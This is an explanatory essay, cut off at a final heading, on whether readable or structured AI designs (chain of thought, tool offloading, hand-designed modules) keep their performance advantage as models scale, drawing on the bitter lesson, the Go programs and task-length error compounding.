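# Whether Readable, Structured AI Designs Keep Their Performance Advantage as Models Scale

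## Readable designs, end-to-end designs and how to compare them

Most AI systems in wide use are neural networks, large sets of adjustable numbers (parameters) that developers tune on data to produce the right outputs. In an end-to-end design, developers train the whole system together and don't require a readable stage between input and output. Other designs have a legibility constraint, which requires some part of the computation to take a form people can read and check. For example, the system may have to write out its working before it answers, or pass its arithmetic to an ordinary program that anyone can inspect.

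Readable designs appeal to people who want to supervise AI systems, and at times they have also performed better. It is unclear whether that performance advantage survives scale (growth in parameters, data or training compute). One reason for doubt is Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods which use more computation eventually beat built-in human knowledge. But a claim that an advantage is shrinking has to specify the property of the design and the units of measurement, because the choice of units can change the answer.

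Much of the evidence concerns language models, which read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words). To produce each token, the computer runs the text so far through the network's layers once, which is called a forward pass. A model that writes a hundred tokens of working before its answer therefore gets about a hundred more forward passes than a model that answers at once.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to tune the network. Researchers usually approximate it as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Davidson, Denain and colleagues note in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) that OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By this formula, its training compute was about 3 × 10^23 operations. Inference compute is the number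 of operations the trained model uses to answer questions, and it grows with every token the model writes.

### Structured, readable and faithful

A design is structured if it has prescribed parts. It is readable if people can follow what happens in those parts or passes between them, and faithful if what people read reflects the computation that produced the answer. Researchers often conflate the three because a designer who labels a part "count the dogs" naturally expects it to count dogs.

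Mixture-of-experts models are structured but not very readable. In these networks, a small component called the router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks ("experts"), so each token uses only a fraction of the parameters. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested whether each expert handles a single domain, such as medicine or mathematics, in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For each expert, the study took the 20 internal features that best predicted when the router would pick it and grouped them by meaning. An expert with a single domain would have all 20 in one group. The average was 11.3 groups, compared with about 16.6 for random assignment. The experts therefore have some theme, but it is too broad to describe with a short label.

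Readability is hard to define because it depends on the reader. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) define legibility as reasoning that is "clear and easy to check" and measure it by how accurately people with little time judge whether a solution is correct. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separately scores whether a typical, unaided person can follow the text and whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. Complete reasoning written in a language other than the user's could score zero on the first measure and the maximum on the second.

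The reader can also be another AI model. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small language models partial reasoning from 12 stronger ones and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, came second to last by this measure. Across all 12, the correlation between accuracy and usefulness to the small models was −0.39, a weaker tendency than that one case suggests. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report on the legibility of their models' reasoning but define legibility differently.

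In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the system reached its output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation that does not match how the system reached it. They think this may be the worst case. They also warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone checks it. Since any explanation loses some information about the computation, they argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a demanding standard, requiring a faithful explanation to identify every causally important factor and correctly describe how the factors combine to guide the decision.

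*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) shows that a design can be structured and readable without being faithful. It studies neural module networks, which turn a sentence into a small program whose steps are trainable modules. To check "All the dogs are black" against a picture, the program finds the dogs, filters for the black ones, counts both sets and compares the counts. The program is easy to read, but in the paper's example the "find" module had absorbed part of the filtering step and missed a dog, and the network still gave the right answer.

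This happened often. The version with the most flexible counting module reached 71.2% accuracy, almost level with an end-to-end model's 71.7%, yet its modules scored only 0.11 for faithfulness, where the best attainable score was 0.89. On this task, changing the modules and adding some training raised faithfulness to 0.47 but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, to 68.7%.

Even reasoning that affects a model's answer may not help anyone catch mistakes. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied a model that analyses code for security flaws. When they suppressed an internal signal that tracked the step "identifies a vulnerability", the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This is some evidence, though not strong, that the step mattered. They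 then gave a jury of other language models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer. The jury graded the analyses with an accuracy of 0.42, below the 0.53 it would have scored by always giving the most common grade. For this jury, the reasoning had low monitorability, which is the degree to which an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its readable reasoning.

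### Four families of readable design

Written reasoning is the most familiar readable design. Suppose a café sells 14 muffins in the morning and three times as many in the afternoon. Before giving the total, a language model writes "3 × 14 = 42, and 42 + 14 = 56". This text is a chain of thought. It is usually easy to read, but the same process generates both the working and the answer. As *Moxia* (2026) points out, a plausible account of the steps is therefore no evidence that the model took them.

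Another family of designs, known as tool offloading, moves part of the work out of the network and into programs and tools. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model translates a logic problem into a formal language and a conventional solver works out the answer. If the translation is correct, the reasoning is faithful by construction, so a reader who doubts the answer mainly needs to check the translation. In program-aided reasoning, the formal language is ordinary code and an interpreter runs it. *Moxia*, a mathematics system, also applies the principle to explanations. The component that writes the explanation receives only the recorded steps of the calculation and cannot add any. Of the system's 4,780 correct answers on its test set, 4,770 came with such a derivation. For most of the other 10, the page shows a notice that no explanation is available.

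With hand-designed modules and workflows, people decide in advance how to divide the work, as in the dog-counting network. For language models, this design is usually a scaffold, which is code and prompts that prescribe steps, roles, checks or tools. Parsel is one of the systems that Davidson and colleagues survey. In it, a language model breaks a programming task into functions described in plain English, a code-writing model drafts several versions of each function, and a search procedure looks for a combination that passes the tests.

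Finally, some designs keep the whole computation in the network but arrange its internals so that people can inspect them. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a model in which each expert has a reference point that the router compares with incoming tokens, and researchers can read the expert's function from that point. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of router and also finds experts with recognisable roles. However, an ordinary router trained with the same recipe produced equally coherent experts, so their coherence comes from the recipe.

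### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The gain from structure is the performance of a readable or structured design minus that of a matched end-to-end design. Most of the difficulty is in matching the two. Ideally, both designs use the same underlying model, data, training compute and inference compute.

Published comparisons probably fail to match inference compute more often than any other condition. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a chain of thought multiplies the compute needed for an answer by up to 10. An elaborate scaffold for programming problems multiplied it by about 80, and a method that generates 100 candidate solutions and submits the one a checker rates highest multiplied it by 200. Some of the resulting gain may come from the extra compute rather than the structure. To find out how much, a researcher would have to let the end-to-end system use the same amount of compute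 in some other way, for example on repeated attempts and a majority vote.

Both sides also need equally careful tuning. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, with the older LSTM. The standard recipe for LSTMs includes dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. In a check on a small LSTM, removing dropout cut the loss (the error in predicting the next token) from 6.5 to 5.9. If the researchers had kept dropout, they would have credited the Transformer with an advantage that came from a poorly tuned LSTM.

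Omissions like this can make a readable design look worse than it is. Kirchner and colleagues found that a model trained to produce checkable solutions was less accurate than one trained only for correctness, and called the difference a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) suggests that part of the tax may have arisen because the original set-up gave the model no room to reason before writing its solution.

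The matching is even less exact for commercial models. Developers often keep parameter counts and training compute secret, so researchers use model generation as a rough proxy for scale. But a new generation usually brings new data and training methods along with any growth in size.

### Three ways to measure the gain

The simplest measure is the difference in score points. If a readable design gets 90% of questions right and an end-to-end design gets 80%, the gain is 10 points. This measure has a ceiling effect. No system can score above 100%, so the difference must shrink as both systems approach that score, however much the structure contributes.

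The ratio of error rates partly avoids the problem of score gaps shrinking as both scores approach 100%. If the readable design scores 90% and the end-to-end design scores 80%, the end-to-end design makes twice as many errors. At 99% and 98% it still makes twice as many, although the gap is only one point. However, faulty benchmark questions can distort the ratio. If wrong answer keys add 4 points of error to both systems, true error rates of 10% and 5% become 14% and 9%, and the ratio drops from 2 to about 1.6 even though neither design has changed.

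Davidson and colleagues use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement a design brings. Their procedure goes as follows:

1. Measure the performance of a model with training compute C and without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of a model with the same training compute and with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ at which the plain model would match the enhanced one.
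4. Divide C′ by C.

In one example, a method that checked solutions step by step scored 8 points higher on a mathematics benchmark than a method that checked only final answers. Using about 200 times more training compute had raised the answer-only method's score by 20 points. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, an 8-point gain would take 200^(8/20), or roughly 8 times, the compute.

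The figure depends on the quality of the scaling data behind it. For chain of thought, Davidson and colleagues got a gain of about 9 on some mathematics benchmarks with Google's PaLM models, but the largest PaLM had too little training for its size. That made extra compute look less useful than it is and inflated the gain. With a different family of models and mostly less mathematical tasks, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, the larger plain model did worse than the smaller one, so the formula returned a meaningless 0.05. The measure also does not apply to tasks that a bare model cannot do with any amount of compute, such as many tasks for agents that browse the web or run code.

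### A worked example

In an invented example, an end-to-end design's error rate falls with training compute C (in arbitrary units) as 0.40 × C^-0.2. Two readable designs, A and B, have error rates of 0.20 × C^-0.2 and 0.20 × C^-0.1. A and B have the same error rate at C = 1 and differ only in the exponent, which sets how fast errors fall as compute grows.

| Training compute | End-to-end error | Design A error | A's lead (points) | A's compute-equivalent gain | Design B error | B's lead (points) | B's compute-equivalent gain |
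|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 20 | 32 | 20% | 20 | 32 |
| 32 | 20% | 10% | 10 | 32 | 14.1% | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,024 | 10% | 5% | 5 | 32 | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 32,768 | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5 | 32 | 7.1% | −2.1 | 0.18 |

Design A's lead falls from 20 points to 5 between C = 1 and C = 1,024, but its compute advantage stays the same. The end-to-end design makes twice as many errors at any given compute, so to match design A at compute C it needs compute C′ such that 0.40 × C′^-0.2 = 0.20 × C^-0.2. This gives (C′/C)^0.2 = 2, so C′/C = 2^5 = 32 at every scale. If anything, the structure is worth more money at larger scales, because 32 times a large training run costs far more than 32 times a small one.

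Design B's gain really does vanish. The same calculation gives C′/C = 32 × C^-0.5, which is 1 at C = 1,024 and below 1 for larger C, where a developer would do better to drop the structure.

A shrinking score gap is therefore compatible with both a constant gain and a disappearing one. The size of the gap does not help much in telling them apart. Design B's five-point lead at about C = 45 is equivalent to using less than 5 times the compute, while Design A's five-point lead at C = 1,024 is equivalent to using 32 times. Researchers need error rates for both designs at several scales to distinguish the two cases.

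Comparing the designs also requires precise measurements. If the measured error rate of Design A were off by up to one point in either direction, the estimate of its compute-equivalent gain could fall anywhere from 25 to 41 at C = 1, and from 13 to 98 at C = 1,024. So a benchmark that the strongest models have nearly solved is a poor test of whether the advantage lasts as models scale, whichever measure is used.

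Another trap, which Davidson and colleagues mention, is that the compute advantage can be measured in two ways. One is how much more compute the plain design needs to match the enhanced design, and the other is how much less the enhanced design needs to match the plain one. For Design A, both measures give 32. For Design B at C = 1, the first gives 32 and the second gives 1,024, because Design B could match the end-to-end error rate of 40% with about a thousandth of the compute. Two papers could therefore correctly report very different numbers for the same pair of curves.

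### Gains that depend on scale

Both patterns appear in real training methods. Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, subtracted the part of the loss that no model could remove, and fitted curves of the same form as those above. An early-style Transformer and a modern one had nearly equal exponents (−0.089 and −0.093), so the modern improvements give about the same multiplicative gain at every scale, as with Design A. The LSTM's exponent was −0.067, so, like Design B, it falls further behind as compute grows. It needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a fairly easy loss target and 29 times to reach a harder one. The researchers estimate that the factor is about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a better exponent as a multiplier on compute that itself grows with compute.

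These results show that a test at one small scale can badly overestimate or underestimate a method. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods hurt small models and help large ones. Neither architecture is a readable design, so the results are not direct evidence about legibility.

How a design's advantage changes with scale also depends on the baseline. As training runs get bigger, the efficiency advantage of mixture-of-experts Transformers over LSTMs appears to grow by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2. A readable design could likewise keep improving relative to an old end-to-end system without improving relative to a current one.

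Extrapolation from small models is also fragile. The Transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold total efficiency gain over LSTMs at 2023 compute levels, but changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves that estimate to anywhere between 485-fold and 35,860-fold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding of scale dependence but suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large scale precisely because they were scaling up. If so, a readable design may have a poor exponent only because nobody has yet worked hard to improve it for large models. A fitted curve would not distinguish this from a limit of the design itself.

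## The view that the gains shrink with scale

According to this view, readable structure substitutes for computation. It helps a small model that could not find a good method alone. A larger model can find the method itself, and the structure may then hold it back. The best-known argument for this view is the "bitter lesson" of Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, starts from the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to treat the computation they have as fixed, and if it were, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But far more computation becomes available in little more than the length of a typical research project. Sutton sees the same sequence of events throughout the history of AI:

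1. Researchers build their knowledge of a subject into a system.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even inhibits further progress.
4. A breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that uses more computation for search and learning.

Sutton thinks search and learning can make use of almost any amount of computation. Search means trying out many possibilities, such as continuations of a chess game, and learning means tuning a system on data or experience.

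Sutton admits that built-in knowledge need not get in the way in principle, but it can for two reasons. The first is that researchers who spend time on one approach have less for the other, and they grow attached to the one they have invested in. The second is that built-in knowledge complicates a system and makes it harder to apply general methods. Only the second reason would count against a readable design that takes developers little effort.

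Sutton's first example is chess. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. But Deep Blue also used human knowledge, which complicates the example. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, place it among the programs that combine search with features designed by human experts.

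In speech recognition, some entrants to a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, a US defence research agency, used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using hidden Markov models, statistical models that needed more computation. Deep learning later reduced the role of human knowledge further. In computer vision, early systems looked for edges or simple solid shapes, or used hand-designed descriptions of image patches. Neural networks replaced them, keeping little built-in structure beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image.

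### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Go, Sutton's remaining example, has the best documentation, because Google DeepMind built a series of programs with less and less human knowledge in them.

AlphaGo searched through possible continuations using two neural networks, one to propose moves and one to estimate who would win. DeepMind first trained the move network on human games. The version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 also used hand-designed descriptions of the board and "rollouts", fast random games that helped it judge a position. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, hand-designed descriptions or rollouts (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017).

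AlphaGo Zero starts by playing random moves against itself. At each position it runs 1,600 simulations, which usually lead to a better move than its neural network alone would choose. Training then adjusts the network to match the search result and predict the winner, and the improved network guides the next round of search.

| Program | Source of training games | Go knowledge supplied by people | Result in Go |
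|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games, then self-play | Rules, symmetries, board features, rollouts | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Human games, then self-play | Rules, symmetries, board features, rollouts | Beat top professionals 60–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Self-play | Rules, symmetries | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Self-play | Rules | Beat a 3-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
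| MuZero (2019) | Self-play | Legal moves in the current position, game results | Slightly exceeded AlphaZero |

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report an experiment that closely fits Sutton's pattern. They trained a network with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of human experts. It played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned through self-play, overtook it within 24 hours, even though the human-trained network was still better at predicting expert moves. However, the human-trained network learned from a fixed collection of games, while self-play produces new games for as long as the computers run. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about human data than about prescribed structure.

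Removing human knowledge also explains only part of AlphaGo's improvement. AlphaGo Master had AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning algorithm, but kept the human games, board features and rollouts. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, AlphaGo Lee rated 3,739, AlphaGo Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. More than three quarters of the rise from Lee to Zero was therefore already present in Master, which still used human knowledge. In a separate test on a fixed set of games, two human-devised changes to the network's design, neither specific to Go, added about 600 points each.

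AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with almost the same settings for every game. AlphaGo Zero had trained on eight rotated and reflected versions of each Go position. AlphaZero stopped using these symmetries, yet *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that it was slightly stronger. This is only weak evidence that the symmetries had become unnecessary, because DeepMind also changed other parts of the training and the version of AlphaGo Zero that AlphaZero played had trained for only three days.

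The chess result bears more directly on readability, because a chess player could inspect how Stockfish, then a leading program, scored a position. Stockfish added up weighted features such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety, each of which could be examined separately. AlphaZero replaced the sum with a network that outputs a single estimate of the result. In 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. Its network's estimates let it examine only 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. The programs used unequal amounts of computation, since AlphaZero ran on four specialised AI chips and Stockfish on 64 ordinary processor threads. DeepMind had also used 5,000 such AI chips to generate AlphaZero's training games.

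AlphaZero still relied on the rules to update the board after each imagined move, list the legal replies and recognise the end of a game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced MuZero, which used a learned network for these tasks. They gave the program the legal moves only for the current position on the real board. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and the same algorithm set records on a suite of 57 Atari video games, for which AlphaZero's approach would have needed a perfect simulator.

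### Why structure might lose its value

One possible reason is that a fixed structure limits what a system can learn. Stockfish's sum could only take account of patterns that somebody had written a feature for. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, similarly argue that a system trained on human ratings cannot discover strategies that the raters fail to appreciate.

The end-to-end design from the earlier worked example has an error rate of 0.40 × C^-0.2. Suppose a structured design has an error rate of 0.05 + 0.15 × C^-0.2, where the 0.05 is the error that the structure makes unavoidable. At C = 1, the structured design has an error rate of 20% and the end-to-end design 40%. At C = 3,125, both have an error rate of 8%. At C = 100,000, the structured design has an error rate of 6.5% and the end-to-end design 4%, and more compute would never bring the structured design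 below 5%.

The structure may instead become redundant without doing harm, because a large model learns from data what a designer used to supply. The compute-equivalent gain then falls towards 1 but not below it. Developers would have to remove a structure that limits the model, but they could keep a redundant one for readability if it took little compute to run.

Built-in knowledge does not inevitably become redundant with scale, even when it is a kind that Sutton specifically advises against building in, such as symmetry. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) studies networks that predict the forces between atoms. Some have rotational symmetry built in, so rotating a molecule rotates the predicted forces in the same way. The study finds that the scaling exponent depends on the architecture, and according to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of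 specialised models, the symmetric networks keep their advantage as scale grows. However, the force-field paper also cites work in which networks without the symmetry caught up when they had enough compute and rotated training examples. The evidence on symmetry is therefore mixed, and a symmetric network is not necessarily readable.

### Text as a narrow channel

The third reason is specific to chain of thought, where a model's intermediate results have to fit into words. Silver and Sutton think it "highly unlikely that human language provides the optimal instance of a universal computer". They expect that systems could learn more efficient ways of thinking, but acknowledge that moving away from human modes of thought may make AI harder to interpret.

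Written text can carry far less information from one step to the next than a model's internal state can hold. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 131,072 (2^17) tokens, so that choosing one token conveys at most 17 bits. Its internal state might be a vector (a list of numbers) with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each. That vector can hold up to 65,536 bits, about 3,855 times as much as a token. A hundred tokens of written working convey at most 1,700 bits, less than 3% of the vector's capacity. Latent reasoning, in which a model passes vectors from step to step without writing text, would avoid this limit.

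But these figures are capacities, and a channel can carry much less useful information than its capacity allows. A token conveys 17 bits only if all 131,072 tokens are equally likely. If one token has a 90% chance of coming next and 1,024 others share the remaining 10% equally, a token conveys about 1.5 bits on average. The vector's figure is also an upper limit, because it counts every distinguishable setting of every number, including tiny differences that have no effect on later layers and entries that largely repeat one another.

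The benefit of a wider channel depends on how much information the next step needs. To work out 3 × 14 + 14, a model has to carry forward the number 42. If the intermediate result could be any whole number below 1,000, that takes about 10 bits, which fits into a single token, so a wider channel would not help. Even a full Go board, with 361 points that are each empty, black or white, takes only about 572 bits to describe. MuZero's internal state does not even have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues count this as an advantage because the program has less to maintain and predict.

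A Transformer can also use the internal vectors it computed for earlier tokens, so text is not the only link between one forward pass and the next. However, the output of its last layer can reach its first layers only through the token it has just written. This narrow channel is therefore most likely to hurt performance on long chains of dependent steps whose intermediate results are hard to put into words, such as a rough comparison of many half-developed plans. The bit counts do not show how common such tasks are.

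### The lesson applied to language models

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies Sutton's lesson to the training of language models. The researchers trained a trillion-parameter model to reason by rewarding it for correct answers, without human examples of reasoning. It learned more from each training example than a 104-billion-parameter version and reached a higher level of performance. It also began to check its own work and explore several approaches in parallel, without having been shown how to do either. The researchers write that "massive computation and scale ultimately overtake human-engineered heuristics".

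If a model already checks its work, a scaffold that tells it to do so should add less. That extrapolates from the work of Tang and colleagues, who were replacing elaborate training pipelines, not the code that surrounds a finished model. They also did a fair amount of designing themselves. When they first scaled up the training, the model's written reasoning was repetitive and hard to read. As part of the fix, they picked the shortest correct solution to each problem, had the model cut redundant passages, and retrained it on the result. By their account, scale made hand-designed guidance redundant in this case, but the final model still reasons in text, which is clear by their measures.

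Silver and Sutton apply the lesson more broadly. They object to prompting models for human-like chains of thought and to rewarding steps in training for matching human examples, because a model may pick up mistaken human methods along with useful ones. They want systems to test their ideas against the world instead.

Sutton is less sure that language models as a whole are an example of the lesson. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel remarks that people have used Sutton's 2019 essay to justify scaling these models up. Sutton replies that they do use massive computation, but also put in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

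### Hand-coded knowledge is not the same as readability

Sutton's 2019 essay attacks hand-coded knowledge and does not discuss readability. The systems it criticises, such as those built on speech sounds or edges, were often both hand-coded and readable, but a readable design does not have to be hand-coded. A model can learn by trial and error to produce a readable chain of thought, and longer chains use more computation. By Sutton's criteria, that looks more like search and learning than built-in knowledge.

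AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's favourite example of non-human reasoning, also has a readable part. This mathematics system from Google DeepMind started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. It found proofs in a way quite unlike a human mathematician, but wrote them in a formal language so that a computer could check every step.

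The Go programs show that prescribed structure can also survive. MuZero learned its model of the game, but its designers kept an explicit search of 800 simulations per move in board games. AlphaGo Zero's network rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. That 2,130-point difference is far larger than the 327 points between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, though some of it comes from the extra inference compute. Schrittwieser and colleagues also compared training with search against a method without it in the video game Ms. Pacman, keeping network size and the amount of training constant. The method without search ended with a much lower score.

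After training, search mattered less in the Atari games than in Go. MuZero played the Atari games well with a single simulation, possibly because its network had learned much of what search found during training. This partly supports the idea that structure becomes redundant, but only after the structure has helped train the network. MuZero's search is also less readable than AlphaZero's. The branches of its search tree still stand for moves, but the tree contains vectors with no assigned meaning instead of board positions.

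### Brooks's reply and the choice of examples

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, which argues that human design had moved rather than disappeared. People built convolution into image networks so that the networks would not have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. They also choose the architecture, assemble and label the training data, and design specialised chips. Brooks concludes that a fair comparison has to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity, data, money and energy.

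The point about design is persuasive, and the 600-point gains from changes to AlphaGo's network are a good example. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) similarly separates Sutton's argument from the popular slogan "Scale Is All You Need", and argues that scale is necessary but does not by itself explain recent progress. Brooks was less accurate about hardware, expecting slowing improvements in chips and rising power use to make Sutton's approach impractical, but developers have since trained models with a trillion parameters. The reply also gives little support to readable designs in particular, because people can put ingenuity into an architecture or a data set without making the resulting system easier to read.

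Sutton also chose his examples after the results were known. The essay does not list the attempts to build in knowledge that succeeded, or the general methods that failed, so readers cannot tell how often the pattern holds. It does not specify how long "in the long run" is either, so a structured method that still leads may lose later.

The classification of methods as computation or human knowledge is also flexible. Hidden Markov models count as computation when compared with the hand-built speech systems they outperformed, but deep learning then improved on them by relying even less on human knowledge. Convolution is counted among the few ideas that modern vision systems retain, although Brooks can reasonably call it human knowledge. Language models will count as a success for massive computation if they keep improving, but if systems that learn from experience replace them, Sutton told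 Patel, that "will be another instance of the bitter lesson".

Sutton concedes in the same interview that the lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not hold for the next 70 years. A stricter test would choose the designs in advance and measure the gain from structure at several scales, as the force-field researchers did for symmetry. *The Illusion of Replacement* finds that comparable measurements are missing for models that work through language.

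## The view that the gains last

The opposing view is that some structure complements scale. A better network for judging chess positions makes a hand-written rule about pawn structure redundant, because both do the same job. But a calculator does a different job from the language model that uses it, and a better model may find more uses for it. The case is strongest for tool offloading, especially program-aided reasoning, because an interpreter runs the model's program exactly.

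### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, errors at different steps are independent, and a single error spoils the result. The model then gets n steps right with probability p^n. Setting p^n = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the number of steps it can complete with even odds:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If a model completes each step of a task correctly with independent probability p, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of n steps, where n is about 0.69 / (1 − p) when p is close to 1. Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth therefore lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

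| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% odds | Steps completed with 99% odds | Success on a 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 | 90.5% |

An interpreter can run millions of steps without error, so success depends on whether the model writes the right program. Suppose it does so 95% of the time, however many steps the program runs. If a model working step by step gets each step right 99.9% of the time, using a program instead raises its success rate on a 1,000-step task by 58 percentage points. If it gets each step right 99.99% of the time, the gain is only 4.5 points. On a 10,000-step task, however, the more accurate model also gains 58 points, so testing only the shorter task would make the gain from structure seem to be disappearing.

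The gain therefore lasts only if people give better models longer tasks. That seems likely in software and mathematics, which have many long tasks, but the gain will vanish on a benchmark of school arithmetic.

The calculation also covers only the steps that a program can do. An agent that has to choose a tool 69 times in a task, and makes each choice correctly 99% of the time, still fails about half of its tasks even if every tool works perfectly.

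### Long tasks in practice

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived the same formula and then tested how well models carry out a long task when they already know what to do. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common five-letter words. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

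All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when answering without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was right in fewer than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would have even odds of still being right at turn 15, so Qwen3-32B's accuracy must have dropped after the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, which supports the idea that scale makes longer tasks possible.

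When the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, the model made more mistakes later. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after 100 turns of correct history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason in writing did not have this problem.

Written reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in one turn. Without it, even the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,750 steps. A readable design therefore complemented scale in these 2025 models, but the result also shows how much a model can do without an interpreter. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a sum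 is a fairly easy case because the additions do not have to be done in sequence.

A model's accuracy can fall with depth even when it is given the correct earlier steps. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, asked models to uncover a hidden rule term by term. At each step, the model received the correct terms so far and new examples in which those terms scrambled the signal from the next one. It had to cancel their effect and name the next term. An efficient method works at any depth, but the models' accuracy collapsed as the number of known terms grew, partly because each step had more terms to cancel than the last. Letting models write, run and revise code prevented the collapse. In Galanti's account of the work, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro stayed accurate to greater depths than small models but still got worse without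 code. The researchers gave these models only a handful of questions per setting.

Studies of AI agents suggest the opposite. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that results on a set of research-engineering tasks fit a constant failure rate for each minute a person would need to do the task. Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve and found that every model's failure rate fell as the task went on. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

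The correction makes long tasks look more feasible and very reliable work look harder. If an agent has even odds on a one-hour task and a constant failure rate, it would succeed on 0.1% of ten-hour tasks and achieve 99% reliability on tasks of about 52 seconds. With the typical curve that Ord reports, the figures are 6% and about 3 seconds. Exact tools might then be worth even more than the simple formula implies where people need high reliability. But a third curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% figure 20 times as long, so nobody knows how quickly reliability falls on short tasks.

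*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* questions whether a long task is a chain of steps. It treats duration as a measure of difficulty, like a chess rating, and explains the data about as well as the chain-of-steps account does. If long tasks fail because they are hard, rather than because they offer more chances for error, exact execution will help less.

### A horizon that scale barely moves

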